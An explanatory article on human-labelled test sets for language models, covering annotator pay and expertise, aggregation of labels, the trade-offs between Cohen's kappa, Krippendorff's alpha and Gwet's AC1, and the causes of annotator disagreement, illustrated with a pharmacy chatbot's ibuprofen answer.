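# Annotator Disagreement and Negativity Bias in Human-Labelled Test Sets for Language Models

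## What is a golden dataset, and who supplies its labels?

A golden dataset is a set of test cases for an AI system, each with a human label that developers treat as the correct answer. Developers of language models test each new version on the dataset to see whether it works better than the last. The name echoes "gold standard", and some makers of testing software treat the dataset as one. *Human Labelled Test Dataset*, a page of Splunk's product documentation, calls the golden set the "single source of truth" for a model's performance.

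Developers get labels from annotators, people they ask to label or rate responses, and from the ratings and complaints of their users. Annotators often disagree about whether a response is good, and the users who leave feedback are not a random sample of all users. Wrong labels from either source are hard to notice, because a model that answers correctly simply loses a point, and the developer may then discard the better version. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) collects estimates of how many labels are wrong in some widely used datasets. The estimates are about 6% for the test portion of CoNLL-2003, which covers recognising names in text, about 24% for TACRED, which covers relations between people, places and organisations, and possibly as high as 30% for GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments with emotion labels.

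### The life of a test case

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot and a customer types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The question goes into a log with thousands of others, and a developer draws a sample. The developer can start with a spreadsheet. Yan's *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* uses columns for the input, the output, any details that help in judging the output, and the label. The first sample can be small; Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures.

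A test case should include the surrounding details, because a tidied-up question can be easier than the real one. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes tests of a model that screens alerts about leaked passwords and keys. When several suspicious strings were close together, the model sometimes reasoned about the wrong one. Examples with only one obvious candidate would have hidden this failure.

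The developer stores the chatbot's answer next to the customer's question. Suppose the answer is that an occasional tablet is fine for most people. Three pharmacists, working separately, read the question and answer and mark the answer as a pass or a fail. Two pass it, but the third fails it because it doesn't warn that taking ibuprofen with some blood pressure drugs can harm the kidneys.

The pharmacists should grade the answers before they see any automatic grade. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it even when it was wrong. Grading first removes that influence, but people also revise their standards as they read more responses, a problem Shankar and colleagues (2024) named criteria drift. A pharmacist who sees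 a kidney warning in the fortieth answer may start to require one, after passing several earlier answers that lacked it.

The developer now has to reduce three labels to one, which is called aggregation. The usual method is a majority vote, which makes this case a pass. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found only three datasets whose creators reported using a probabilistic method instead, which can give more weight to annotators who seem more reliable. Another option is adjudication, in which another person or a discussion settles the disputed case. A senior pharmacist might well side with the minority here. After a majority vote, though, the file records only "pass", and the kidney warning is lost unless the developer keeps the individual labels.

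Months later, the chain has a new version of its chatbot that words its answer differently. The old "pass" applied to the old answer, so the developer can't reuse it for the new one. Pharmacists could grade the new answer too, but few companies can pay for that at every change. Many use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' responses, and check the judge against the golden dataset. The developer gives the judge the old questions and answers, compares its grades with the pharmacists' labels, and adjusts its instructions until the two match closely enough. The judge then grades the new answers. Matching the judge to the human labels can also carry over any habitual mistake in them, which then affects the comparison of every later version. GitHub's engineers treat a judge's output as one more prediction and send uncertain or high-stakes cases back to people.

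### Five kinds of label

The pharmacists gave a simple verdict, but developers also ask annotators for several other kinds of label. The table shows five kinds for the ibuprofen question.

| Kind of label | What the annotator supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A good answer, for comparison with the model's | "It depends on which tablets you take, so check with a pharmacist first." |
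| Pass/fail label | A verdict on one response | Fail |
| Rating on a scale | A position between bad and good | 3 out of 5 |
| Pairwise preference | A choice between two responses, sometimes with a tie allowed | The second response is better |
| Rubric criterion | A requirement with a point value, and a mark for met or not met | "Warns about kidney damage", 5 points, not met |

Reference answers and the requirements in a rubric can be used to grade new responses. They also help an LLM judge. Researchers at the technology group Prosus tested judges on programming questions from the site Stack Overflow. Judges given a reference answer recognised good answers 84% of the time, a better result than when they were asked to reason step by step without one, according to Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers?*. However, a good response may look nothing like the reference answer. A rubric works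 better for varied responses because it splits quality into separate requirements. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of medical conversations, each criterion has a positive or negative point value, so a response can also lose points for something harmful, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains.

Yan prefers pass/fail labels, which are quick to give and easy to count. They work best where the line between good and bad is clear. Anthropic's engineers consider a task good only if two experts in the field, working separately, would reach the same verdict. The ibuprofen case would not meet this condition, so the engineers would rewrite it.

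Ratings hold more detail, but one person's 3 may be another person's 4. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) count 4 and 5 as satisfied and the rest as dissatisfied, and they found it useful to adjust an automatic judge's scores to each user's habits. Pairwise preferences avoid the scale because the annotator only has to compare, but comparing can also be hard. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two crowd workers chose which conversation in each of 175 pairs the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same". They made the same choice 47.4% of the time.

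### Experts, crowd workers and users

Expert annotators have professional knowledge of the subject, which makes them expensive to hire. Mercor, a San Francisco firm that hires professionals to grade AI output, puts its average rate at $86 an hour, as Angelo reports in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (2026). The work can involve much more than assigning labels. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert* advertises a pilot study, at $60 to $80 an hour, in which 25 practitioners each complete a task from their own field and then rank five models' attempts at it.

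Crowd annotators come from a general pool, usually through a website. On Prolific, one of the larger sites, the recommended minimum pay is $12 an hour and the absolute minimum is $8. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists an additional fee of about 43% for companies. Labelling 500 responses, with three annotators per response and five minutes per label, would take 125 hours. Crowd workers at the recommended minimum would cost about $2,100, including Prolific's fee. Experts at Mercor's average rate would earn $10,750, before any fee to the firm.

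Trained annotators cost more than crowd workers, but they can notice things that crowd workers miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied chatbot replies to people in distress. One behaviour they examined was endorsement, where a reply agrees with the person's account of who or what is to blame. Two annotators with clinical training, working separately, agreed on 30 instances of it. A majority vote of crowd workers caught 18 of these (60%), although the crowd workers had definitions and knew to look for endorsement. Thirty instances is a small number, and the trained annotators agreed less about endorsement than about comfort or reframing. Still, the crowd also rated friend-style and therapist-style replies as about equally helpful, although the friend-style replies contained more endorsement. A test set of those helpfulness ratings would not have shown this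 difference.

Training and supervision can make labellers somewhat more accurate. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) compared several groups of labellers at Microsoft's search engine Bing against the judgements of real searchers. Relative to typical crowd workers, the best crowd workers were 19% more accurate at five times the cost, and Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate at eight times the cost. GPT-4 was more accurate still at a twentieth of the cost, but the researchers had used searchers' judgements to choose its instructions.

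Those searchers knew what they were looking for, which no outsider does. A user who rates a chatbot's response has the same advantage. The rating may be explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a star score, or the developer may infer implicit feedback from what the user does next, such as correcting the chatbot or thanking it. The developer pays no wages for either kind. Outsiders are poor at inferring what the user knows directly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to name the emotions in their own social media posts and then had strangers label the same posts. Averaged across emotions, strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race identified 29% of the emotions the writers had reported, and strangers who differed on at least two of those traits identified 24%. Language models identified half, but they also labelled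 many emotions that the writers had not reported. Satisfaction is similarly hard to judge from outside. Wang and colleagues compared general-purpose LLM judges with 90 users' own ratings of 6,474 responses and found correlations between 0.13 and 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation was 0.36 for a judge given a summary of the user's past ratings.

Users often can't tell whether an answer is correct. The customer with the headache knows whether the question was about one tablet tonight or a daily dose for a bad knee, and can tell at once whether the answer addressed it. But the customer may well give a thumbs-up to a confident answer that leaves out the risk to the kidneys. The pharmacist sees the omission but has to guess which use the customer meant.

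A user's action can also have little to do with the quality of the output. When a developer dismissed an alert, GitHub's engineers could not assume that the alert was false. The developer might have already replaced the leaked password, accepted the risk, or only wanted to clear the alert.

*Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008), a paper on search engines, ranked judges by these kinds of knowledge. It called them "gold" if they had set the search topic and had expertise in the task, "silver" if they had only the expertise, and "bronze" if they had neither. Language model developers often call an expert's label "gold" even though the expert never asked the question. By the 2008 definitions, a pharmacist's label on the ibuprofen case is silver.

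### Random error and systematic bias

The obvious response to unreliable labels is to collect more of them. That works against random error, which pushes labels in no particular direction: an annotator misreads a line or gets tired, and the next annotator makes a different slip. (Some disagreement is no error at all, since two careful pharmacists can weigh the same risk differently.) Systematic bias pushes the labels the same way each time. If a developer averages *n* independent ratings from one pool of people, the expected squared error of that average is

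*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

where *σ*² is the variance of single ratings and *b* is the gap between the pool's long-run average and the value that the developer wants to know. More ratings shrink the second term towards zero. They do nothing to *b*.

A majority vote can make labels more or less accurate, depending on how often each annotator is right. If annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently, a vote of three is right about 90% of the time and a vote of five about 94%. But if most of them misunderstand a kind of question, so that each is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 32%. Thomas and colleagues give an example from search. Some people type a query only to reach a particular website. Assessors who do not realise this give that website no credit, and further labels from the same assessors repeat the mistake.

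Annotators can disagree a good deal without changing how systems rank, and the ranking is often all a developer needs. Soboroff and colleagues found low agreement between their gold, silver and bronze judges, yet changing the judges caused only small, consistent shifts in the scores and rankings of search systems. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) also reports low agreement and stable rankings after two new annotators re-labelled each topic of a more recent search test. Averaging over many items removes much of the random error, and a bias that affects every system equally cancels out when they are compared. The crowd workers' failure to notice endorsement would not cancel out, because endorsement was more common in one style of reply than in the other.

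User feedback has its own selection bias, since the developer hears only from those who choose to respond. Anthropic's engineers describe such feedback as "sparse and self-selected". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8,000 of 10,000 conversations leave the user satisfied. If 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the developer receives 80 good ratings and 80 bad ones. The chatbot then appears to satisfy half its users when the true figure is 80%, even if every rating is honest. Ten times the traffic would produce 800 of each, which would shrink the margin of error from about 8 percentage points to about 2.5 but leave the estimate at 50%.

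## How is agreement between annotators measured?

Developers can check their annotators by having two or more of them label the same answers separately and comparing the labels. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers that two annotators label the same way. If two pharmacists each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as good or bad and agree on 80, their percent agreement is 80%.

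Some of those matches may be luck. Two people who toss coins instead of reading will match on about half the answers, and people who label at random will match more often if they both favour the same label. If each calls 90% of answers "good" at random, both will say "good" 81% of the time and "bad" 1% of the time, for 82% agreement. So 80% agreement can be respectable or poor, depending on how often the pharmacists use each label.

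Statisticians therefore devised chance-corrected agreement coefficients, which subtract the agreement that random labelling would produce. Three of the best known are Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, and each defines random labelling differently. The choice of coefficient can matter a great deal, as two invented samples with 80% agreement show.

| Labels from the two pharmacists | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample |
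|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 40 | 80 |
| Both say bad | 40 | 0 |
| Only the first says good | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says good | 10 | 10 |

Each pharmacist calls 50 answers good in the balanced sample and 90 in the lopsided one.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two annotators who label the same items. Its formula is

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the chance level gives 0, and anything lower gives a negative number. In Cohen's model of chance, each annotator labels every answer without regard to its content but keeps to their own overall proportions. If the first calls a share *g*₁ of the answers good and the second a share *g*₂, then

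*c* = *g*₁*g*₂ + (1 − *g*₁)(1 − *g*₂)

For the balanced sample, *c* is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. For the lopsided sample, *c* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, use the same case to show why a negative score for 80% agreement is reasonable. Each pharmacist calls 10 answers bad. They disagree most when they pick 10 entirely different answers, which produces 20 disagreements. That happened here, so 80% is the lowest agreement possible when each pharmacist calls 10 answers bad.

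### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *D*ₑ is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all the labels given by both pharmacists.

For the balanced sample, the bag holds 100 "good" and 100 "bad" labels, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 100 × 100 / (200 × 199) = 0.503 and alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.503 = 0.60. For the lopsided sample, the bag holds 180 "good" and 20 "bad" labels, so *D*ₑ is 2 × 180 × 20 / (200 × 199) = 0.181 and alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.181 ≈ −0.11.

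Alpha matches kappa here only because the two pharmacists are equally strict. Suppose instead that one passes 70 of 100 answers and the other passes only 30 of those 70. They agree on 60 answers. Cohen's kappa is calculated from each person's own pass rate, which gives an expected agreement of 42% and a kappa of 0.31. Alpha is calculated from the pooled labels, regardless of who assigned them, which gives an expected agreement of about 50% and an alpha of 0.20. Alpha is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants the annotators to be interchangeable.

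Some guides obscure this difference. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything. But the formulas in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from Gwet's handbook, show that alpha is nearly identical to Scott's pi, an older coefficient that also pools the labels. The two differ by a small-sample correction, which has little effect once there are more than a few items.

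### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet designed AC1 to avoid results like the −0.11 above. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) sets out the theory. AC1 has the same form as kappa, (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), but a different *c*.

In Gwet's model, annotators are certain about some answers and toss a fair coin for the rest. Only answers that involve a coin toss can produce agreement by chance, and they do so half the time. So *c* is half the share of such answers. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from the labels, on the reasoning that an even split between "good" and "bad" may be a sign of guessing. If *g* is the average share of answers that the annotators call good, the estimate is 4*g*(1 − *g*), which gives

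*c* = 2*g*(1 − *g*)

For the balanced sample, the estimated share of answers that involve guessing is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Half of that gives *c* = 0.50, so AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. For the lopsided sample, the estimated share is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, so *c* is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.76.

The method's weakness is its estimate of how often annotators guess. If half the answers really are bad, pharmacists who know their subject well will split their labels evenly, and the formula will put the share of guessing at 100%.

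### Several annotators, missing labels and ratings

The coefficients also differ in the kinds of data they can handle. The table combines the results above with the properties that James lists.

| Measure | Balanced sample | Lopsided sample | More than two annotators | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% | By averaging over pairs | No | No |
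| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 | No | No | Weighted kappa |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.11 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | Yes | Yes | AC2, its weighted version |

With more than two annotators, the usual method is to compare every pair. The ibuprofen answer had two passes and one fail, so one of its three pairs matched, for 33% agreement. Three people choosing between two labels can't score lower, because at least two of them must match. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the general minimum, which is 40% for five people. Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled approach to larger groups, but every answer must have the same number of labels. Alpha and AC1 allow missing labels, which helps when a developer divides several hundred answers among a team. An answer with only one label adds nothing to alpha, since there is nothing to compare it with.

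For ratings, a measure of agreement should also account for the size of each disagreement, because a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, both in the observed agreement and in the agreement expected by chance. With linear weights on a five-point scale, ratings one point apart count as 0.75 of a match and ratings two points apart count as 0.5. Quadratic weights give more credit for these small gaps, with 0.94 and 0.75. Alpha accounts for the size of disagreements by using a measure of distance between ratings.

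In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored how easily people could obtain and run various AI models for geographic data. When they disagreed, their scores were always one level apart. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.912, higher than the unweighted figure. Partial credit suits a developer who will average the ratings but can mislead one who will convert them into a yes-or-no verdict. Wang and colleagues, for instance, counted 4 and 5 as satisfied, so a 3 against a 4 would be a complete disagreement in their data.

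Unbalanced labels still affect weighted kappa. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal texts, reports that when one rating accounts for most of the data, small changes can move weighted kappa over a wide range, including below zero.

### A case with expert scientists

The lopsided sample is extreme, but real data can give similar results. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. A second scientist independently assessed the reviews of 27 of the papers, so 908 criticisms have two labels for correctness. The scientists judged significance only for criticisms they had marked correct, and evidence only for those they also found at least marginally significant.

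| Judgement | Criticisms with two labels | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Enough evidence or not | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The coefficients disagree even about the order. Significance has the highest kappa of the three judgements and the lowest AC1.

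Kim and colleagues attribute the gap on correctness to the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low despite high agreement because one label dominates. They therefore treat AC1 as their main measure. Their published figures imply that about 89% of the correctness labels were "correct". Each of the 908 criticisms had two labels, so about 200 of the 1,816 labels were "not correct". The scientists disagreed about 129 criticisms, which account for 129 of those labels. The remaining 70 or so come from about 35 criticisms that both scientists rejected. So when one scientist rejected a criticism, the other also rejected it only about a third of the time.

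The same calculation gives about a fifth for human-written criticisms and about half for AI-written ones. Kappa reflects this difference, at 0.12 and 0.47, but AC1 is nearly the same for both, at 0.81 and 0.84, because it captures that the scientists mostly agreed the criticisms were sound. They agreed much less about which ones were wrong, which matters because the team also built a test set for AI reviewers from these labels.

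### The dispute over unbalanced labels

Critics object that kappa can change even when the annotators' accuracy does not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two annotators each label 90% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. If half the answers are truly good, the annotators agree on 82% of them and kappa is 0.64. If 95% of the answers are truly good, the annotators still agree on 82%, but kappa falls to 0.25, while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.76.

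AgreeStat criticises the idea of chance behind kappa because Cohen's *c* describes a real probability of agreement only if the annotators' labels are unrelated, and competent annotators' labels are related. The formula also gives odd results. If only one annotator gives every answer the same label, kappa is 0, however often the other agrees. In *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two people differed on one statement out of 30 and had a kappa of 0 for this reason. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports the same result for annotators who checked model outputs that were mostly correct. If both annotators give every answer the same label, kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

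The best experimental evidence for AC1 comes from Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen, so the researchers knew every right answer. They arranged the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs and calculated how much of the agreement in each session was luck. They counted lucky agreement as twice the agreement on wrong answers, because two people guessing between similar bars are as likely to agree on the wrong one as the right one. True agreement, which excludes luck, averaged 0.56. AC1 averaged 0.60 and percent agreement 0.69, while kappa and alpha both averaged 0.24. In the most unbalanced sessions, kappa fell to 0.04 although true agreement was still 0.56.

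These results apply best to annotators who try hard and guess only when they can't tell, roughly as Gwet's model assumes. The experiment with bars did not test people who approve nearly everything out of habit. Vach and Gerke make a related criticism of Gwet's 2008 comparison, in which the "true" value came from the theory behind AC1.

Kappa's defenders reply that its low scores are a fair warning. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) cites an argument by Kraemer and colleagues that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the things it measures are nearly all alike. For example, when 95% of answers are good, the two 90%-accurate annotators each call 14% of all answers bad, but only about a third of those really are bad. A "bad" label from either annotator is therefore much less trustworthy than before, even though the annotators are just as skilled.

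AC1 can hide this problem. Two people who label 90% of answers good at random agree 82% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.78, which is higher than the 0.76 for the lopsided sample. With two labels and 80% agreement, the highest possible AC1 is 0.76 and the lowest possible kappa is −0.11. Both occur when the annotators never agree on a case of the rarer label.

The same thing can happen when a developer checks an LLM judge. Rehman and colleagues had two people and a judge decide whether 175 statements in chatbot answers were supported by the passages the chatbot had retrieved. The two people agreed with each other 95.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62 and an AC1 of 0.95. The judge agreed with them 93.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of −0.01 and an AC1 of 0.93. Such a judge is meant to find unsupported statements, but this one seldom flagged the same ones as the people did. By AC1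 alone, it would still seem almost as good as a person.

Percent agreement is easy to understand, and it was the best guide in the bar experiment to which sessions had more true agreement. It is weakest when annotators choose from a long list of possible faults. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which annotators looked for 31 types of bias in news sentences. For one sentence, two annotators chose no types in common, but they still matched on 26 of the 31 because both had left those 26 unticked. Adding irrelevant types to the list would have raised their agreement further.

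Alpha is the most adaptable of the four measures, but unbalanced labels affect it the same way they affect kappa, so switching from kappa to alpha doesn't settle the dispute.

For a golden dataset, it often helps to report agreement on each label separately. In the balanced sample, 80 of the 100 "bad" labels had a matching "bad" from the other annotator, compared with none of the 20 in the lopsided sample. These counts show the problem without any correction for chance. If bad answers are too rare to assess agreement on them, the developer can add more to the agreement check, although the resulting kappa will then describe the enriched sample and not everyday traffic. Choosing the main coefficient after seeing the results would let a developer report 0.76 instead of −0.11 for the lopsided sample. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing it beforehand and reporting it with percent agreement, the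 frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient.

### Thresholds and margins of error

Reports often describe a coefficient with a verbal label. The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch (1977), who called values of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The balanced sample's kappa of 0.60 is moderate, but one more match would raise it to about 0.62, which is substantial. Other authorities recommend minimums of 0.67 or 0.80, and both values fall below these.

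No single cut-off for acceptable agreement suits every purpose. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot over thousands of answers can tolerate a lot of random disagreement, because much of it averages out, but one who uses single labels to decide whether medical advice is safe can tolerate much less.

Landis and Koch's terms were also meant for kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, applied them to AC1, and many researchers have since done the same. Kim and colleagues, for example, describe their AC1 of 0.82 as "almost perfect". Vach and Gerke reject the practice because AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often much higher. With AC1, the two people who label at random and call 90% of answers good have "substantial" agreement on this scale.

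A single figure also doesn't show how much the result depends on which answers were sampled. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values. For the balanced sample, kappa's interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.76, which covers most of "moderate" and most of "substantial". With 400 answers in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.52 to 0.68. James prefers intervals to significance tests, which show only whether agreement differs from chance. A developer usually needs to know how large the agreement is.

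Kappa is especially unstable when labels are unbalanced, because it then depends on a few cases. Suppose the pharmacists had both said "bad" about two of the 20 disputed answers in the lopsided sample. Kappa would rise from −0.11 to 0.08, while AC1 would go from 0.76 to 0.78. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young* contains a real example, in which raters coded the same recovery stories twice. On whether the narrator had a physical illness, their first and second codings matched 98.2% of the time, but mean kappa was 0.22, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.65.

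A developer can calculate an interval with the bootstrap, which means drawing a new sample of 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculating the coefficient. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If the answers come in groups, the developer should draw whole groups. The 908 criticisms came from 27 papers, and the same two scientists assessed every criticism of a given paper, so the criticisms provide less independent evidence than 908 separate cases would. Kim and colleagues resampled whole papers for their main results but give no intervals for kappa or AC1.

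### Agreement and correctness

Even a perfect score shows only that annotators are consistent. If neither pharmacist knows that ibuprofen can be risky with some blood pressure drugs, both will pass the answer that omits the warning, and their shared mistake will count as agreement under every coefficient. James warns that instructions can have the same effect if they are too simple or push everyone towards the same mistake. Tight deadlines can too, since hurried people rely on the same shortcuts.

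The bar experiment shows how common shared mistakes can be. When the two longest bars differed by a single pixel, pairs of people agreed 52% of the time. By the researchers' method of counting luck, both people were wrong in 19% of pairs, more than a third of the agreements. When the difference was eight pixels, both were wrong in about 1% of pairs.

Low agreement does not necessarily mean that the labels are bad, because careful people can have good reasons to disagree. To check whether labels are correct, a developer needs evidence from outside the group of annotators, such as the drug's official safety information in the case of the ibuprofen answer.

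## How often do annotators disagree about a response, and why?

Annotators often disagree about chatbot responses, even when they are professionals judging work in their own field. In recent studies, two annotators gave different labels to between about a fifth and almost two-thirds of the items. Much of that range comes from the form of the question, because a yes-or-no label leaves less room to differ than a five-point scale. Annotators can also disagree because they are tired, which clearer instructions won't fix, or because the question is vague, which can confuse even a rested annotator.

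### Measured disagreement

For HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, physicians judged whether a response to a conversation met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, nearly all with two physicians each, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. OpenAI reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, which must come from a different calculation, since the physicians in this analysis were unanimous in 77.5% of cases.

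OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, including industrial engineering and property sales. Professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupation without being told which came from a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Average agreement between graders was 70.8%. Two graders who gave the same verdict counted as full agreement, a tie and a win counted as half, and opposite winners counted as none. Graders who tossed a coin to pick a winner would reach 50%.

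On five-point scales, exact matches are less common, but many disagreements are small. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models about governments that restrict people's rights, for instance after a natural disaster. Two people rated 100 of the answers on a scale from strong rejection of the restriction to strong endorsement. They chose the same point for 56% of the answers and were within one point for 95%. They were judging which position each answer took, not whether it was good.

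Ratings of quality varied more in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), in which 33 people on a graduate computer science course rated chatbot responses from 1 to 5, with two people per response. The two ratings were the same in 35.7% of cases, one point apart in 36.3%, two points apart in 18%, and three or four points apart in the remaining 10%. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined, whereas each point on the human-rights scale had its own description. That may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the tasks and the people also differed.

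UPHELD is a set of everyday conversations, such as tutoring sessions and customer service calls, that professional scriptwriters wrote. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) had models write the next turn at each point in these conversations. Five people then compared each model's turn with the scriptwriter's, without knowing which was which. They judged whether the two had similar content, whether they had a similar style, and whether the model's turn was reasonable. All five agreed on about 25% of the data points, and the average kappa was 0.33.

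Agreement rates depend on how many annotators must agree and how many labels they can choose from, so these figures don't show that UPHELD's annotators were three times less reliable than HealthBench's physicians. If five people choose between two labels, and each independently picks the more popular one 76% of the time, all five will agree on about 25% of the items, but any two of them will agree on about 64%. UPHELD's annotators also had up to five levels to choose from, while the physicians had two.

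The last example involves labels that are harder to apply. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested systems that generate astronomy research questions from papers published before a cutoff date. Annotators read abstracts of later papers and decided whether those papers had answered each question, made partial progress on it, posed it without answering it, or not addressed it. They also judged what the later papers implied about each question's premise. A non-expert who had worked on one of the systems and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 questions. They chose the same label 41% to 44% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17 for each judgement.

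Five language models also labelled the 90 questions. On whether later papers had answered the question, their kappa was between 0.17 and 0.26 with the professional team and close to zero with the non-expert. The two newest models agreed with each other on 67 of the 90 (kappa 0.60). A developer who compared only those two models would have thought the labels far more reliable than a comparison with the human labels suggests.

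### Easy and difficult cases

Comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, and several show that annotators disagree more when the options are close in quality or hard to tell apart. Subasic and colleagues mixed two kinds of control in with the model-written turns, a random line and a paraphrase of the scriptwriter's own line, and annotators agreed on these more than on anything else. In GDPval, professionals agreed more about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human's. Developers should therefore expect more disagreement when comparing two good versions of a chatbot than when comparing a good version with a poor one.

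Some items also divide more than one group of people. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers labelled 20 texts, half of which had divided a set of language models. The measure of disagreement was Gini impurity, the probability that two labels drawn at random from those for one text will differ. It was 10 percentage points higher for texts on which an earlier group of human coders had split than for texts on which they had been unanimous, and 14 points higher for texts that had divided the models than for those that had not.

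HealthBench offers only weak evidence that physicians disagree most about responses of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split over those in between, but they measured quality by the physicians' own labels, so a response that divided the physicians counted as middling by definition. In a check that removed most of this circularity, quality explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

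### Five causes and how to separate them

The three pharmacists could have disagreed about the ibuprofen answer for at least five reasons. One way to find the cause is to change one factor and keep the rest the same.

| Cause | Example | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | A pharmacist misreads the answer | The day | The person, the answer and the instructions |
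| Vague instructions | Nobody has said whether a missing warning is a fail | The instructions or the labels | The people and the answers |
| An underspecified question | The customer doesn't say which tablets they take | The details in the question | The people and the instructions |
| Different standards or values | One pharmacist accepts a small risk and another doesn't | The person | The answers, the instructions and the facts available |
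| Different knowledge | One pharmacist doesn't know about the kidney risk | The facts available | The people, the answers and the instructions |

Standards are the hardest to isolate, because two people differ in many ways at once. The most informative design is fully crossed, which means that every annotator labels every answer. If they also label everything twice, a developer can break each label (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) into five parts:

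label = *m* + *a* + *r* + *c* + *e*

Here *m* is the overall average, *a* is how far the whole group rates this answer above or below that average, and *r* is the annotator's general leniency. The term *c* is a particular annotator's settled view of a particular answer, such as that of a pharmacist who passes most answers but always fails one without a kidney warning. The remainder, *e*, changes from day to day. If each annotator labels an answer only once, the developer can't tell whether an unusual label reflects a settled view (*c*) or a slip (*e*).

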